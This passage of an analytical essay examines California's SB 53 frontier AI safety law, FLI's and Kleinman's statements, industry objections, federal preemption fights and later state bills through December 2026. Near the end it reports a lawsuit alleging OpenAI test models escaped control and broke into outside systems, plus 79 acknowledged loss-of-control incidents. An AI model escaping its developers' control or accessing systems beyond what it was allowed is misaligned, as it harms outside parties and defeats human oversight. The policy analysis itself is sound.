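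Only the attorney general can sue for the fines. The state's Department of Justice had estimated that an earlier draft would require eight staff and about $2 million a year, and said it could not do the work without new money, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). That draft still sent incident reports to the attorney general, so the final law probably costs the department less. Enforcement still depends on whether the department has people with the time and technical knowledge to compare a company's conduct with its framework.

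### FLI's role

FLI was a registered supporter of SB 53. The bill's sponsors were Economic Security California Action, the Secure AI Project and Encode, a youth-led AI policy organization. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its September analysis, both list FLI among dozens of supporters, including labor unions, child-safety groups and the University of California.

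At the September hearing, Encode and Economic Security California Action testified for the bill. Representatives of the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, then stated their support. Nobody spoke for FLI, but this is weak evidence about its wider effort, since the committee allowed only two witnesses on each side and FLI could have worked on the bill elsewhere. Still, these records do not show that FLI contributed to the text or won any votes.

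The lists also leave some doubt about which version FLI had endorsed, because the committee's staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the September amendments. In October, Kleinman removed that doubt by applauding the law as signed, even though it lacked the independent audits FLI had requested in its 2024 letter on SB 1047.

### The industry's objections and the charge of weakness

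CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. In a joint letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces, they argued that a law about dangerous models should not depend on the size of the developer. This was their best point, because the working group had also cautioned against thresholds based on company size, citing DeepSeek, a comparatively small Chinese company that built an influential model.

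The trade groups overstated the problem when they described smaller developers as excluded, because those companies still have to publish basic information and report incidents. Wiener argued in the bill's defense that a startup should not carry the same burden as Google, Meta or OpenAI. That is a reasonable choice about cost, but it does not make a smaller company's model less dangerous, and the bill's findings say that further legislation may be necessary for such companies.

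The groups also complained that a paperwork error could bring a $1 million fine, and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. That amount is the maximum, and the fine must depend on how serious the violation is. They thought the 15-day deadline for incident reports was too rigid because a company might not yet know all the facts. The law largely addresses this by requiring only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use in the first report, which the developer may amend later.

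Their case against special whistleblower rules was weaker. They argued that existing law already protected employees who reported illegal conduct, but the working group was concerned that a company could do something dangerous, such as releasing a model in breach of its own safety policy, without breaking any law. They had more reason to worry about confidentiality, because the Office of Emergency Services will hold sensitive material that hackers or foreign governments might want. SB 53 requires the office to restrict access but leaves the details to the office.

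Some of the objections in the official analyses concern text that Wiener had already removed. The Chamber of Progress, for example, objected to a $100 million threshold for computing costs, which the final law does not contain.

Unlike the trade groups, Anthropic endorsed the bill. It would have preferred federal rules, but wrote that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It liked SB 53's reliance on disclosure and criticized SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates". Anthropic also argued that without a legal requirement, companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. The argument is sound, but Anthropic said it already followed the practices in the bill, so it had less to change than a competitor that did not.

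The opposite criticism is that industry pressure had left the bill too weak. The committee's account of the changes supports this. Its staff called the final enforcement provisions "much more lenient" than SB 1047's and noted that the deleted audits had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation. The strongest reply is that Newsom had vetoed the stricter bill a year earlier and his administration took part in negotiating this one, so Wiener may have had to choose between a weaker law and another veto. Still, without the audits, outsiders must rely heavily on what companies say about themselves.

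### Kleinman's statement of 3 October 2025

Kleinman called the signing "a landmark moment", which is fair for what Newsom's office described as the country's first frontier AI safety law. His claims about public opinion and other industries need more qualification.

He said demand for stronger AI legislation "continues to grow" among large majorities of both parties. As evidence, he said 82% of Republicans wanted limits on what AI is allowed to do and more than 70% of voters supported government action to set safety standards. He named no poll for either figure, so readers cannot check the questions, dates or samples. Even if accurate, the figures do not show growth, which would take at least two polls at different times. He gave no figure for Democrats.

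High support for AI rules in general is plausible, since Gallup found that 97% of Americans thought AI safety and security should be subject to rules. They agreed much less on who should write them. 54% said the U.S. government should make rules for private companies, and 53% said companies should develop shared rules together (respondents could evidently choose both). A Republican who wants some limits on AI may therefore not want California to set them. Neither of Kleinman's figures measures support for SB 53.

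Kleinman also said that lawmakers had begun to establish "the same safeguards that exist for every other industry", naming drug companies, aircraft manufacturers and "your local sandwich shop". This comparison misdescribes SB 53. A drug company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration to sell a new medicine, and an aircraft manufacturer needs the Federal Aviation Administration to certify its design. A sandwich shop in California needs a health permit and must pass inspections against standards it did not write. An AI developer needs no permission under SB 53 to release a model. The law instead requires large developers to publish their own safety policies and allows the state to seek fines if they break them.

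The campaign for SB 1047 had used a more careful version of the sandwich shop comparison. In August 2024 Yoshua Bengio, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote to California's leaders that potentially catastrophic AI systems faced fewer regulations than "sandwich shops or hairdressers", TIME reported. They were describing a gap in the law, which Kleinman suggested SB 53 had started to fill with equivalent rules. The four professors had called SB 1047 the "bare minimum for effective regulation". SB 53 falls short of that standard because it dropped the audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases.

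Kleinman answered none of the trade groups' objections about company size, confidentiality, whistleblowers or fines. On the charge that the bill had become too weak, he conceded only that "more work remains," without saying what work. He could have named the missing audits in a sentence, though a short statement celebrating a new law is not the place for a detailed rebuttal.

He ended by calling for federal standards to protect "our children, our communities and our jobs", and said states would have to act until those existed. SB 53 offers little protection to children or jobs. At the September hearing, Wiener mentioned chatbots that had encouraged children to kill themselves, and said the bill might or might not cover such cases. Under the final definition, a single suicide falls far below the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. The law also has no provisions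 on job losses, so a state that shares Kleinman's concerns about children and jobs will need other laws.

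## Should states wait for Congress? Kleinman's case for state laws

Many opponents of SB 1047 and SB 53 argued that Congress, not California, should regulate frontier models. Kleinman responds that states must act until Congress sets a strong standard. By early December 2026, Congress had neither set such a standard nor stopped states from setting their own.

### The case for a single federal law

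A developer usually offers the same model in every state. If each state wrote its own rules, the developer might face fifty definitions of a dangerous model and fifty reporting deadlines. In practice, the strictest large state would set the rules for everyone, including people who cannot vote for its legislators. National security is another argument for federal rules, because federal agencies have intelligence about foreign hackers and weapons programs that a state emergency office lacks.

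OpenAI made a similar argument against SB 1047 in August 2024. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) reported that the company wanted Congress to regulate AI so that states would not create a confusing patchwork. OpenAI's letter also cited national security. In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the Assembly, the company asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had made a safety agreement with a federal agency or signed the European Union's code of practice. SB 53 includes a more limited provision, which allows the state to accept an equivalent federal rule on incident reports in place of its own.

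OpenAI has since sent mixed signals. Stan (2026) writes in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that the company's top strategist has called the state-by-state route "reverse federalism", while its president helps fund a super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited sums) that wants to preempt state AI laws.

Some people who don't sell AI models share the objection. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued that a federal framework would help consumers and industry only if it replaced state rules. According to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025), Vice President JD Vance argued, on more partisan grounds, that preemption would keep "progressive" states from controlling AI's future. Even Bengio and Anthropic, who spoke in favor of one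 or both of Wiener's bills, would have preferred federal rules.

The worry about a patchwork is reasonable. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) counted 1,071 AI bills across the 50 states in that year's sessions, although many concerned other subjects, such as deepfakes. California's legislators applied the same reasoning within the state when they included a provision in SB 53 that bars cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

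### What Congress and the White House tried

Congress can preempt state laws under the Constitution's supremacy clause. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, distinguishes permanent preemption, which replaces state laws with federal ones, from a moratorium, which pauses the states' power and need not set a federal standard. People on both sides of the dispute, including FLI, commonly call either one "preemption".

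The House's ten-year moratorium of 2025 would have applied to existing state and city rules as well as new ones, as Branch explained in *Stop AI Preemption* for the consumer group Public Citizen. Senate negotiators tried to save it with a five-year version that exempted subjects such as child safety, but that deal collapsed before the 99-to-1 vote.

On 20 November 2025 congressional Republicans tried again to preempt state AI laws, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (2025) calls this a last-minute attempt. It also identifies a drafting problem in many such proposals, which exempt "generally applicable" state laws even though courts have said little about what that phrase would mean for AI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, urged Congress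 to keep preemption out of the defense bill and argued that any federal AI law should be "a floor, not a ceiling". The attempt failed.

President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December. A president cannot repeal state laws, so the order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass a law preempting state AI regulation.

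In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made a more serious proposal. Their draft would create a federal framework and preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). State attorneys general could still seek penalties from companies, but the federal government could freeze a state's lawsuit by filing its own. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that two more Republicans and two more Democrats supported the bill. A safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

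None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. SB 53 was still in force, and Bonta said his office was monitoring compliance. In *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Moses (2026) nevertheless counted California's laws among the Justice Department task force's targets.

### Kleinman's reply

In October 2025 Kleinman said states would have "no choice but to continue filling the void" until strong federal standards existed. He does not claim that states are better than Congress at regulating AI. In March 2026 he objected to "federal preemption without meaningful guardrails", so he might accept a strong federal law that overrode state ones. Bonta's position is firmer, since he wants states to be free to go further than federal law, whatever Congress enacts.

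Kleinman's argument is convincing against a moratorium. Striking down SB 53 without replacing it would free developers from duties they already have, and Congress can still override state laws later. The argument is harder to apply to a proposal like Obernolte and Trahan's, because it then depends on whether the federal rules are strong enough to justify losing the state ones, and Kleinman has not said what he would count as strong or meaningful. He has made no known statement on that draft, and his statements do not answer the objection about national security.

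Two of his three comparisons with other industries also help opponents who want one set of national rules. In a TIME op-ed in November 2025, which the Future of Life Institute quoted in its newsletter, he again compared AI companies with airlines, drug companies and sandwich shops, and said that exempting AI companies from safety standards would be "corporate welfare". That is a fair complaint about a moratorium. But Congress gave aviation safety to a national regulator, largely excluding the states, and drug approval is also federal.

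In March Kleinman blamed "Big Tech and their allies in the administration" for the push against state laws. He accused David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, of trying to block child safety legislation in Utah. In its introduction to his statement, FLI went further and claimed that polls showed "no one thinks preemption is a good idea except Big Tech". This is wrong, because Londono and several House Democrats have supported versions of preemption.

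Polls favor Kleinman's side, though by less than FLI suggests. The Heritage Foundation's *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, a conservative argument against preemption, cites a survey in which 57% opposed adding it to the NDAA, 19% supported it and about a quarter took neither side. Some opponents may have objected more to using a defense bill than to preemption itself. FLI's newsletter reported what appears to be the same result as the public rejecting preemption "by a 3-to-1 margin", without mentioning that the question was about the NDAA.

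In FLI's own February 2026 survey of 1,004 likely voters, more than eight in ten supported human oversight of AI (Future of Life Institute, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 2026). Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements, which tends to push people with mild views to one side. The finding supports Kleinman's claim that voters want rules, but it doesn't show that they want states to write them.

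Kleinman's November 2026 statement on the midterm elections was headlined "The pro-human movement is winning". But people vote for a candidate for many reasons, so the results are weak evidence of what voters think about preemption.

### The meaning of the 99-to-1 vote

Kleinman has cited the Senate vote as evidence that Congress "resoundingly rejected" an attempt to stop the states. This accurately describes the vote itself.

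The 99 senators did not necessarily want states to regulate AI or oppose preemption in general. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the Senate push for a moratorium, voted with the majority after the compromise collapsed. A photograph accompanying *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) shows him standing next to Trump at the signing of the executive order five months later. MultiState warned within days of the vote that preemption could return as part of a broader federal AI bill, which is roughly what happened.

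The later failure of the NDAA attempt is better evidence that a ban on state laws with no safety rules attached lacks support in Congress. Senate rules also make such a ban hard to pass. A budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority, but a moratorium outside that process would probably need 60 votes, as the Center for American Progress noted, and therefore support from both parties. A bill that also contained real safety rules might get that support.

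### "Both blue and red states"

In October 2025, Kleinman predicted that both blue and red states would keep legislating. At the time, California had the only frontier safety law. New York's legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet signed it, according to MultiState's *2026 Legislative Session Dates* (2025). She signed it that December, days after Trump's order. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026.

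Kleinman was right about the blue states but has so far been wrong about the red ones, at least on frontier models. In October 2026, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* listed three states with frontier AI laws: California, New York and Illinois. Democrats control the legislature and the governor's office in all three. The list did not include Utah, the conservative state Kleinman singled out in March.

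His prediction holds up better if it covers AI laws of every kind. Republican-controlled Texas passed a general AI law in June 2025 that prohibits, among other things, AI systems intended to encourage self-harm or crime. By June 2026, according to Levy, states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warning, with bills on children's use of chatbots and employers' use of AI as well as on catastrophes. Prominent Republicans such as Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, have also opposed preemption, though a Republican can defend a state's right to regulate AI without wanting a law like SB 53.

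The three frontier laws are fairly similar, which weakens the patchwork objection. New York's bill originally covered companies that had spent at least $100 million on training a model. The final law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same threshold as California's, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state to do so. A company can deal with these differences by meeting the strictest rule everywhere. This would be harder if states set conflicting standards for the models themselves.

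Wiener and the lawmakers behind the New York and Illinois laws don't think their laws are enough. In September 2026 they called on frontier developers to agree among themselves to slow down, with independent verification. In their letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they said such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They added that an agreement would not replace state or federal action, according to the California State Senate.

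### California after SB 53

In 2026, California's legislators returned to the audits that Wiener had dropped from SB 53. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, creates a class of state-approved auditors that a developer may choose to hire. If someone later sues that developer over harm from its AI, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the developer's liability. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, requires anyone who audits AI to join a state registry from 2029 and meet standards of independence. Moses points out that neither law requires a developer to have an audit.

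On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to implement the audit laws faster. He also asked them for recommendations by 16 November on mandatory independent verification, auditors placed inside companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. Two years earlier he had vetoed a bill that required annual audits and a shutdown capability.

Bonta sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had failed to secure and monitor its testing, and that experimental models had escaped its control and broken into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face. OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models gained access to outside networks, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). If Bonta's account is right, the case supports Kleinman's view that states cannot simply wait for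 Congress, and it suggests that publishing a safety framework does not by itself keep a model under control.

The new legislative session opened on 7 December with bills on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. State senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act would require the leading developers to report monthly on how they use their computing power. Early accounts differ on how its limits would work. Focal News first reported a cap on the share of computing power companies could devote to self-improvement, which the Office of Emergency Services would adjust quarterly. A day later, its *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) described powers the office could use only after certain findings that AI was advancing dangerously fast.

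McNerney proposed continuous oversight by outside evaluators and a temporary pause on developing self-improving AI. The wider package would create safety standards and require emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Another proposal, the Assure Act, would place outside auditors in AI companies and let state officials halt a model's training in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026).

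Bonta, Encode and the Secure AI Project are sponsoring Becker's bill. Neither FLI nor Kleinman has a known position on any of these 2026 measures. FLI probably sympathizes with the limits on self-improvement, since its policy director, Mark Brakel, called in September for pressure on AI companies to limit the practice immediately. FLI's *Policy and Research* page says only that the institute promotes AI legislation "at state and federal levels".

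Bonta said he was "not holding my breath" for Congress to pass a law like Becker's. California may not be quick either, because a bill passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted to treat it as urgent. That would give Congress at least a year to preempt it before it applied to anyone.
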